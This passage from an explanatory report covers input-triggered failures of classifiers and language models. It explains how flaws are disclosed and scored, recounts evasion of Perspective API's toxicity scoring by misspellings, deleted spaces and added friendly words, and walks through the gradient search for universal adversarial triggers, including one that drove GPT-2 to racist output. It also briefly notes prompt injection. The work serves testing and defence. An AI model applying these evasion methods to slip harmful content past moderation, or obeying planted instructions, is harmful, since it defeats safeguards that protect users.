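# Input-triggered failures of deployed language models and classifiers: how they are found and reported

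## What an input-triggered failure is, and the steps from discovery to repair

An email provider's spam filter sorts each incoming message into the inbox or the junk folder. It makes mistakes every day, and nobody reports most of them. Suppose an advertiser discovers that adding one particular harmless sentence to the end of any advertisement gets it into the inbox nearly every time, while the same advertisements without the sentence still go to junk. The filter's overall accuracy may not have changed, but anyone who learns the sentence can now use it to get advertisements past the filter.

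A trigger is an input, or part of one, that consistently makes a system fail when similar inputs do not. Triggers affect both language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) and classifiers, which assign a label or score to a text, such as "spam" or "toxic". Depending on its type, a system may assign the wrong label, leak private data, stop halfway through a reply, or follow instructions that a stranger planted.

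Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter to distinguish ordinary errors from flaws worth reporting. Everyone who runs a learned model expects it to make mistakes, so a report of one misjudged email is of little use; at most, the developer adds the email to the training data. Even a report of thousands of missed emails may change little. A report becomes valuable, they argue, when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. They also accept that some outputs are so unacceptable that even a single occurrence is worth reporting.

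To show that part of an input triggers a failure, the finder has to confirm that the failure recurs when the input is run again. The finder also has to narrow the cause to a small part of the input, usually by deleting parts until the failure disappears, and check that similar inputs without that part succeed. For example, a filter meant to block advertisements might pass some that contain a particular sentence. If it also passes similar advertisements without the sentence, the finder has learned that the filter is bad at catching advertisements, but has no evidence that the sentence is a trigger.

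### The parts of a deployed system

People usually use a language model as part of a deployed system, which also includes filters, instructions and other software. A message typically goes through an input filter first, which may be a classifier or a list of banned strings and can block the message. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. A common word is usually one token, and a rare name several. The model receives only the numbers, not the letters. It calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. An output filter checks the reply, sometimes while it is still appearing on the screen. Tools such as web search or a mailbox let the system fetch material and act on it, and whatever they fetch also goes through the tokenizer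 into the model. Not every product has all of these parts.

Suppose a user asks about a person with an unusual name and gets no usable answer. The input filter may have mistaken the name for part of a banned phrase. The tokenizer may have split the name into pieces that were rare in the model's training data. The model may have learned to refuse similar questions. The model may also have answered well, but the output filter cut off the reply at the name. Or a search tool may have returned a page whose text disrupted the answer. These failures look much the same in the chat window, but repairing the wrong component will not fix the problem.

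Developers want to know how the person who found a failure reached the model. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts, and the developers among them emphasised that one model reaches people through many products. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available through a website, a programming interface (API) and other companies' software. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A failure that appears in the app but not through the API suggests a problem in the software around the model, but does not prove it, since the app may also add its own instructions to every message.

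### Four classes of trigger

Some triggers are ordinary, correctly spelled words and phrases. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a word that appears mostly in abusive ones can by itself raise the score of a polite sentence. Users of Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, ran into this problem.

A person can still read a word that contains a misspelling, a stray full stop or a look-alike character from another alphabet. But the tokenizer splits the altered word into different tokens, so the model receives a different sequence of numbers and may not connect it with the original word.

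Rare tokens, also called glitch tokens, are vocabulary entries that barely appeared in the model's training data. The tokenizer still uses them, but the model has learned almost nothing about what should follow them.

In the last class, the surrounding context causes the failure, even though the question stays the same. An irrelevant remark next to a mathematics problem can cause such a failure. Prompt injection can too, when an assistant follows instructions in text such as an email as if its user had given them.

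The classes describe what a trigger looks like, and they overlap. For example, a string of odd words and symbols may also be a universal trigger, which causes the failure when added to many different inputs.

### How people find them

Users discover many failures without looking for them, for example by noticing that a chatbot goes wrong every time they enter a particular name or emoji. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort complaints in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, covering the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2025. Users most often raised validity and reliability, which roughly means whether the chatbot does its job correctly. The categories do not separate input-triggered failures from ordinary mistakes, which presumably account for most of the complaints.

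Deliberate searches differ in what the searcher can access. White-box search requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The searcher can use them to compute a gradient, which estimates which replacement token at each position in a candidate trigger would push the model furthest towards the failure. The search program tests the most promising replacements, keeps whichever actually helped, and repeats the process.

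In a black-box search, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, changing one word at a time and checking the result. The search is much faster when the system returns a score rather than only a yes or no, because a fall from 0.81 to 0.74 shows that a change helped even though the label stayed the same.

Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Triggers sometimes transfer, meaning that one found on an open model also works on a closed one, and outsiders can build an imitation of the closed model. The first CVE entry (a numbered record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) for a problem caused by a machine-learning model concerned a product from the email-security company Proofpoint. According to Cattell and colleagues, an attacker with many sample messages and the scores the product gave them could train a copycat model, and the mitigation was to limit the information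 the product returned.

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel distinguish in-house testers, contracted testers, and outsiders with no contract with the developer. The outsiders run a legal risk, because terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel want developers to offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

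### The two error rates

A classifier can err by flagging a harmless text, which is a false positive, or by missing a harmful one, which is a false negative. The counts below are invented.

| Texts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| The same harmful texts, trigger added | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier misses, here 50 of 500, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 190 of 9,500, or 2%. Because harmless texts are so much more common than harmful ones, even a 2% rate produces 190 of the 640 flags on ordinary texts, about 30%.

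With the trigger added, the false negative rate rises from 10% to 80%. A developer whose test set doesn't contain the trigger will keep measuring 10% and miss the failure. The obvious repair is to lower the score at which the classifier flags a text, but this can also block more harmless texts. If it doubles the false positive rate to 4%, the classifier will block another 190 harmless texts, whether or not anyone uses the trigger again.

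### The path of a report

For some thirty years, software security has handled reports through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a repair or an agreed delay. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has arranged such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Announcing a problem before a remedy exists gives attackers information that users can't act on. But if everyone stays silent, users never learn what they were exposed to. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* says that no formula settles the balance and calls disclosure a "wicked problem".

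The finder first reproduces the failure and records how to do so. The finder then notifies the vendor, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer or many vendors are involved. The vendor triages the report by checking that the problem is real and deciding how urgent it is. Next it develops a patch, which for AI systems means any change that stops the reported failure, whether to the model, its vocabulary, a filter or the surrounding software. Finally, the parties disclose the failure publicly.

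The problem may not stay secret until publication. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party involved and each week that passes, and that someone else may find the same problem independently. It adds that evidence of real attacks is usually a reason to publish sooner.

### What CVE and CVSS do

A CVE number lets the vendor, the finder and everyone who runs the product know that they are talking about the same problem. Security tools built over more than 25 years rely on these numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. They should give a separate number to each vulnerability that a developer could fix independently, and they may not refuse a case only because the product uses AI. EchoLeak, a prompt injection against a Microsoft assistant, received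 a number in this way.

CVSS is the usual scale for severity, from 0 to 10. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the bands for version 3: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, but a year later *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) still described version 3.1 as the most used. It has two main ingredients:

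Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

The first line multiplies values for how the attacker reaches the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user must take part (UI). The second combines the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component, the score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

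A trigger that makes a chatbot leak private data to anyone on the internet would typically score 7.5 (high) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on an exploitability of 3.9 for an easy remote attack and an impact of 3.6 for a serious loss of confidentiality. If the leak occurs in only one run out of ten, one rater may still call the attack easy because repeating a prompt takes almost no effort. Another may call it complex because success depends on chance, which lowers the score to 5.9 (medium). *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* lists such disagreement between raters among the known weaknesses of CVSS. Even when raters agree, the score measures only severity, and The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) repeats the standing caution against using it alone to assess risk.

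### Why models strain these arrangements

A failure that appears only one time in ten can lead a vendor to close the report before anyone scores it. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can trigger the failure on one run and not the next. If a trigger succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, a vendor's analyst who tries the prompt ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no failure, and may in good faith close the report as not reproducible. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 runs. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears.

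Flaws often transfer between similar systems, so a finder may need to notify a dozen companies. As Longpre and colleagues point out, each company learns of the flaw only if the finder reports it to that company directly. Their proposal, FLARE-AI, is a form that sends one report to all of them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel. Shared flaws are also hard to catalogue. The CVE Program requires a single number when several products share the vulnerable code and recommends separate numbers when they do not. Two companies' models may fail on the same trigger because they learned from similar text, even though they share no code. Taken literally, the CVE rule would give each vendor a separate entry for what the finder sees as one flaw.

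A programmer can usually correct a conventional bug at a specific place in the code, but a learned behaviour is spread across a model's weights. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing it may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. Vendors who need a faster fix can add a filter instead. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting around "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A classifier that screens for harmful requests looks very much like inherently imperfect detection. When the security firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector in 2019, CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note, but the finding never received a CVE number.

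Other failures fall outside the scale. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) had to improvise a CVSS rating for prompt flooding because version 3.1 had no official one. A toxicity classifier that marks polite sentences as abusive because of one word is even harder to rate. It leaks nothing, corrupts no data and stays online, so a rater could reasonably enter zero for all three kinds of loss, giving a score of 0.0. Researchers therefore increasingly use the word "flaw" for any reproducible undesirable behaviour of an AI system, whether or not it counts as a security vulnerability.

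Repairing a model can destroy the evidence that it failed. With installed software, users apply the patch themselves, and anyone can keep the old version and test it. The company that builds a hosted model usually also runs it, so it can change the model for everyone overnight, often without a version number that users can see. Cattell and colleagues observe that the problem is then no longer reproducible. An outsider checking the original claim has only the finder's saved inputs and outputs, and whatever the company chooses to confirm.

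## Perspective API: words and spellings that changed toxicity scores

Perspective API is a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. In February 2017, the month it launched, researchers found ways to make it give wrong scores. They published their test sentences with the scores, so others could rerun them later and see what Google had fixed.

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), the developers took millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic"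 to "very healthy", and trained a model on the ratings. A higher score means the model is more confident that a comment is toxic, not that the comment is nastier. Each website chooses its own threshold for hiding a comment or sending it to a moderator.

The New York Times, Vox Media and other publishers built Perspective into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used its scores to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. An error in Perspective could therefore affect the training and evaluation of language models as well as comment moderation.

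### How a classifier comes to rely on single words

The simplest text classifiers give every word a weight and add up the weights. This formula reproduces Perspective's early failures, although it is not the exact formula Perspective used. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 toxic comments and 90,000 harmless ones. The word "gay" appears in 500 of the toxic comments (5%), because people often use it as an insult, and in 180 of the harmless ones (0.2%). It is 25 times as common in toxic comments, and one standard method takes the natural logarithm of that ratio as the word's weight, here 3.2. The starting value is the logarithm of 10,000/90,000, or −2.2, because most comments are harmless. Suppose the same method gives "idiot" a weight of 3.8, "you" 0.4, "not" −0.2 and "love" −1.5, and that the other words have weights of about 0. A word that never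 appeared in training also gets 0. The classifier adds the starting value and the weights to get a sum s, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A website hides every comment that scores 0.70 or more.

| Comment | Sum | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | −2.2 + 0.4 + 3.8 = 2.0 | 0.88 | Hidden |
| You are an idiiot | −2.2 + 0.4 + 0 = −1.8 | 0.14 | Shown |
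| You are an idiot love | −2.2 + 0.4 + 3.8 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 | Shown |
| You are not an idiot | −2.2 + 0.4 + 3.8 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.86 | Hidden |
| I am a gay man | −2.2 + 3.2 = 1.0 | 0.73 | Hidden |

The misspelling removes the only strong evidence of an insult. The friendly word offsets part of that evidence. "Not" barely changes the score because it is about as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones, and a sum of separate weights can't represent one word reversing another's meaning.

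The comment in the last row insults no one. Its score is, apart from rounding, the share of training comments containing "gay" that were toxic (500 out of 680). The classifier would learn this even if every training label were correct. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) gives the same explanation for Perspective's false positives: most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender really were toxic, so the model learned to associate the names with toxicity.

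### Altered spellings and negated insults

Hosseini's team at the University of Washington tested Perspective through its public demonstration website, where anyone could type a sentence and see its score. They had no access to the model's weights, so they could not use a gradient search. They chose nine of the website's sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election, all scoring between 79% and 91%. They altered the insulting words by putting a full stop or spaces between letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. All nine scores fell to 20% or less. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" went from 89% to 17% when "stupid" became "stuipd".

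The team also tried the opposite test, adding "not" so that the sentences no longer insulted anyone, but the scores changed little. "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" still scored 81%, compared with 90% for the original.

An alteration that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so an abuser could compile a dictionary of spellings and reuse it. But nine sentences are too few to show how often misspellings fool the system, especially since the team kept trying alterations until one worked. Hosseini and colleagues noted that Perspective coped fairly well with random changes to toxic words. It gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, which suggests it treated them as unfamiliar rather than harmless.

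They suggested training the model on altered spellings, though they noted that training could not cover every variant of every word. They also suggested running a spell-checker first, which they said could increase false positives, and temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly failed the toxicity check, since an attacker needs several attempts to find a spelling that works.

### Friendly words

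In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) examined whether such weaknesses were limited to Google's classifier. They rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from published research, five that read text as words and two that read it as short sequences of characters. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses hateful texts or flags harmless ones.

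In one experiment, between 10 and 50 unrelated words were added to the end of each hateful text. For a word-based neural network trained on tweets, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27 when the added words were common English words, and to 0.15 when they were typical of harmless tweets. F1 for the character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Retraining on examples with added words recovered most of the loss, bringing the neural network's F1 back to 0.68 or higher.

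In the attack named in the paper's title, the researchers deleted all the spaces in a text and added the word "love". To a word-based classifier, a sentence without spaces is one long unknown word, so "love" is the only word it recognises. In the invented example, the sum would be −3.7 and the probability 0.02. F1 fell to 0.01 or less for all five word-based classifiers, while the two character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55. Character-based classifiers do better here because fragments of an insult remain when the spaces are removed.

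Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the nine sentences from 2017 on Perspective. The averages below come from the two teams' published scores.

| Version of the nine sentences | February 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Altered spellings | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| "Not" added | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Spaces deleted and "love" added | Not tested | 0.34 |

Google had evidently changed the model, and the old misspellings worked much less well. But one of the nine still scored only 0.38, and the new attack brought every sentence below 0.40, the level under which Perspective described a comment as unlikely to be considered toxic. The attack made both changes at once, so it is unclear from these scores how much "love" contributed by itself.

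The researchers traced the friendly-word problem to the way classifiers choose the label with the most support across the whole text, even though one hateful part is enough to make a text hateful. They suggested looking only for signs of hate, for example with keyword lists. Adding friendly words would not affect such a detector, but it would wrongly flag people who quote an insult in order to condemn it. Perspective already produced too many similar false positives. For example, adding a swear word to "I love you" raised its toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

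### Names of groups

Jigsaw's own researchers reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because they named an identity group. The researchers generated test sentences from templates so that they could change only the name of the group.

Dixon and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem, based on the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier can rank the comments about one group perfectly and still score all of them too high, and an AUC calculated for that group alone would not show this. They therefore mixed comments about the group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. If harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other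 things, the AUC falls. The measure's inventors later acknowledged that it has limitations.

### How Google learned of the failures and responded

Hosseini and colleagues ran their tests on 24 February 2017 and published the results before the end of the month. Their paper mentions no advance notice to Google, so this was ordinary public criticism rather than coordinated disclosure. Google had to some extent invited criticism, because Perspective's developers described the system as early-stage and published models and data so that outsiders could explore its strengths and weaknesses.

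Jigsaw was unusually open about the group-name failure. It published the problem, then ran a public competition on it using about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. It also published guidance on choosing thresholds, along with model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it performs. By 2020, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* described Perspective as having improved greatly in response to its critics.

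Jigsaw was less open about changes to the model itself, retraining Perspective without giving users a version number or a full list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe how this affected research. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 newly counted as toxic, so the number of toxic openings fell by about half. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark, although only the scoring tool had changed.

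### HateCheck: a list of tests instead of chance discoveries

Each of these studies began with a weakness that someone happened to think of. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) was designed to test hate-speech classifiers systematically. It used functional testing, a method from software engineering in which a tester specifies one behaviour at a time, writes inputs with a known correct answer, and counts how many the program gets right.

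To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flagged people who quoted abuse to object to it. From an initial list of 59 behaviours, the team kept 29 that they could test with short English texts whose correct answers were uncontroversial. They dropped humour, for example, because people disagree about which jokes are hateful.

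Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, such as "I hate immigrants". The other eleven contain harmless texts that look similar, such as "I love immigrants". The team filled most of the templates with the names of seven groups and asked five people to judge each text. It then discarded the texts the judges disagreed on, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 texts.

They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on someone's identity and counting 50% or more as hateful. These are some of the results:

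| What the test contains | Example | Correct answer | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | I hate [group]. | Hateful | 98.6% |
| Two letters swapped | I haet [group]. | Hateful | 88.7% |
| Digits in place of letters | – | Hateful | 68.2% |
| Neutral mention of a group | I live with two [group]. | Harmless | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | I love [group]. | Harmless | 54.0% |
| Denial of a hateful statement | No [group] deserves to die. | Harmless | 3.8% |
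| Hate speech quoted to condemn it | – | Harmless | 15.6% |

Perspective flagged most misspelled hate and usually did not flag neutral mentions of groups. Its accuracy was close to 80% for each of the seven groups, whereas one of the research models in the same study was about half as accurate on texts about women as on texts about the other groups. But Perspective classified just 5 of the 133 denials correctly, almost four years after Hosseini and colleagues showed that adding "not" made little difference to its toxicity score. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier team used the general toxicity score, but both suggest that the model reacted to hostile words without taking account of how the sentence used them.

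The harmless texts are essential to the method. A second commercial product, Two Hat's SiftNinja, labelled nearly everything harmless, so it got 96.2% of the denials right but caught only 9% of the hateful texts. Perspective made the opposite error, catching 89.5% of the hateful texts but clearing fewer than half of the harmless ones.

Röttger and colleagues warned that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Developers could add training examples that resemble the tests a classifier failed, but those examples might introduce new biases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten other languages, with spelling tests adapted to Arabic and Mandarin script.

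### The character-level model of 2022

Google later addressed misspellings by changing how Perspective reads text. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) explained that a model with a fixed vocabulary is vulnerable to misspellings, emoji and deliberate disguise. Their new model has no fixed vocabulary and reads the bytes that a computer uses to store text, one for each unaccented letter. At every position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines them, weighted by score. It learns which blocks are useful during training. A doubled letter changes a few of the blocks in a word and leaves others intact.

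Google trained this model on 38 million labelled comments, mostly in English but covering 18 languages, and added examples designed to reduce bias against particular groups. In Google's own tests, which included disguised text, it matched or outperformed strong alternatives overall. It was slightly worse on ordinary English comments than a fixed-vocabulary model that Google had tailored to online comments. Lees and colleagues claimed only to have improved performance on disguised text, and described the work as ongoing.

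Soon after the update, outside researchers Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins built a new set of test sentences. Their paper, *Critical Perspectives* (2023), reported further "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

### Moderation classifiers since then

Similar failures appeared in more recent tests of Perspective and its competitors. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about 5 million queries to five commercial moderation services from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud business between March and August 2024. They measured error rates on four collections of labelled texts, swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, and estimated how much each word contributed to a score. They concluded that the services frequently relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech.

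Google's cloud service, a separate product from Perspective, gave the most extreme result. It labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, though half of the 400 were harmless. The texts came from ToxiGen, a collection that researchers built partly with a language model, so the exact rate may not carry over to real comments. The service's false positive rate across all of ToxiGen was 39.1%, which doesn't show how badly it performed on texts about this group.

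Perspective, by contrast, flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the same collection but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Many of the hateful texts insult a group by implication, without slurs, so a classifier that depends on particular words has few cues to detect them. The five services therefore tended both to flag harmless comments that named a group and to miss hateful ones that avoided obviously hateful words.

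In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) found that small language models, a newer kind of classifier, also relied too heavily on surface features of text, in this case names and formatting. The models they tested sort film reviews, news articles and software bug reports. Their method identifies the words that most influence a model's decision, then has another language model rewrite the text around those words without changing its meaning. It found 2.3 times as many confirmed failures as simpler methods of altering text. None of the models tested was a moderation system, so the study does not show how often today's toxicity filters fail.

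### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is still running in October 2026, but its last day will be 31 December, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and says it will not help users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

Some possible replacements for Perspective share its weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but its default model name always refers to the latest version, so a researcher's results may again change without warning.

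In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the comments. They also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. After the service closes, researchers can still look up those scores, but they cannot rerun the nine sentences from 2017 unless Jigsaw releases the models.

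## Universal triggers found by gradient search

The researchers who fooled Perspective chose their misspellings and friendly words by hand, but someone who has a model's weights can use a program to choose the text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) described a program that finds a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model into one particular error when added to almost any input. They used it on classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019.

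Anyone can reuse a published trigger without having the model's weights, but Wallace and colleagues also wanted to use triggers to learn about the models. A word that causes failures on thousands of sentences points to a general pattern in the model's behavior, while a failure on one sentence may come from something unusual about that sentence.

### The search

A program that attacks an image classifier can make each pixel slightly darker or lighter. Text doesn't allow this, because no token is slightly different from "the". But a language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how the model's output would change if those numbers moved. The search has six steps:

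1. Choose the error, for example labelling positive film reviews as negative, and the length of the trigger. Fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every review in a batch. For each review, compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Average the losses.
3. Compute the gradient of this average loss at each position in the trigger.
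4. At each position, estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would change the loss, and shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated fall.
5. Run the model with the shortlisted tokens and keep the sequences with the lowest measured loss.
6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

In symbols, the search looks for the trigger t that minimises the average of L(ỹ, f(t; x)) over all inputs x. Here f is the model, "t; x" is the trigger followed by the input, ỹ is the label the searcher wants, and L is the loss. The estimate in step 4 is

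estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, and g is the gradient at that position. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate, because it treats the loss as if it rose or fell in a straight line. Wallace and colleagues adapted it from HotFlip, an earlier method for altering one input at a time.

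The estimate makes the search practical. Testing 50,000 tokens directly would require running the model on the whole batch 50,000 times for each position. With the estimate, the program computes one gradient, does 50,000 short multiplications, and directly tests only the shortlist, which had 20 to 100 tokens in these experiments.

Step 5 can use beam search, which keeps several partly improved triggers at once, in case the best choice at the first position leads to a poor one at the second. For question answering, the program kept five sequences and tried 20 tokens on each. Beam search helped considerably on that task but made little or no difference for classifiers.

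### One replacement step

The numbers in this example are invented, and each embedding has only two numbers instead of the usual several hundred. The first word of the trigger is "the", with embedding (1, 1). The average loss is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14 for the label "negative". The gradient is (0.5, −1.0), so increasing the embedding's first number should raise the loss, and increasing its second should lower it.

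| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +0.5 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| tapping | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| zoning | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The program shortlists the two tokens with the best estimates and runs the model with each, because the estimates can be wrong. "Zoning" had the better estimate, but "tapping" gives the lower loss, so it replaces "the". The gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding, and "zoning" is further away, where the slope has changed.

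A loss of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.33, so most reviews will probably still get the right label. The program moves on to the second word of the trigger, then the third, and then starts again with another batch.

### What the triggers did

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier of film reviews. They barred the search from using words that express an opinion, because putting "awful" in front of a favourable review changes its meaning. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy was 46% with a single trigger word and 13% with ten.

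The next test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is making music". It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The trigger was one word added before the hypothesis. On entailment pairs, three models averaged 89.94% accuracy without a trigger, 0.55% with "championship" and 0.23% with "nobody". The paper's abstract reports the 0.55% figure. With "nobody", one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

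These figures probably overstate the failure. "Nobody a man is making music" is garbled, but a careful reader might say it no longer follows from the premise. "Championship" adds something the premise doesn't mention, so "neutral" is defensible too. Wallace and colleagues did not have people relabel the altered pairs.

For question answering, they used SQuAD, in which a model reads a paragraph and answers a question by picking out a phrase from it. They chose a target answer for each type of question, put it inside the trigger, and let the program choose the surrounding tokens. For "why" questions, the target was "to kill american people". They counted an attack as successful only when the model returned exactly the target answer.

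The paper's best-known number, 72% of "why" questions, comes from a model that the search never used, though the researchers adjusted the trigger to suit it. The search used BiDAF, which gave the chosen answer to 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions. The same trigger worked on 49.7% of them when the researchers tried it on a version of BiDAF with a newer kind of embedding, ELMo. They then deleted tokens from the trigger, checking the ELMo version's answers as they went, and reached 72.9%.

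GPT-2 has no labels to flip, so the search looked for a trigger that raised the probability of a set of target texts. Thirty racist sentences written by the researchers were enough to find one, a nonsensical sequence of six tokens ending in a word for a racial group. Of 100 texts that the smallest version of GPT-2 produced after this trigger, the researchers judged 63 explicitly racist and 98 either offensive or about race. The group's name alone led to explicit racism in only 2 of 100 texts. The model received no other text in these tests. The paper also claims that the trigger works when unrelated text follows it, but supports this with a few printed examples.

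The researchers published their code and triggers, and pointed readers to a public GPT-2 demonstration where they could try their own inputs. The paper doesn't mention a report to OpenAI. The researchers end by asking who is responsible when a model produces such text from a seemingly harmless input, but they don't answer the question.

### Transfer to other models

The triggers transferred well on SNLI. The search used gradients from only two of the three models, but the third lost the most accuracy on entailment pairs, about 90 percentage points.

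The question-answering results were weaker. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of questions that got the chosen answer when the researchers inserted only that answer into the paragraph, followed by the percentage with the full trigger. They built the triggers using only BiDAF.

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 → 31.6 | 3.2 → 14.2 | 12.9 → 49.7 | 0.0 → 20.6 |
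| Who | 13.8 → 48.3 | 14.5 → 21.9 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 → 44.0 | 19.2 → 20.8 | 26.5 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 → 46.7 | 5.4 → 9.4 | 0.6 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 9.4 |

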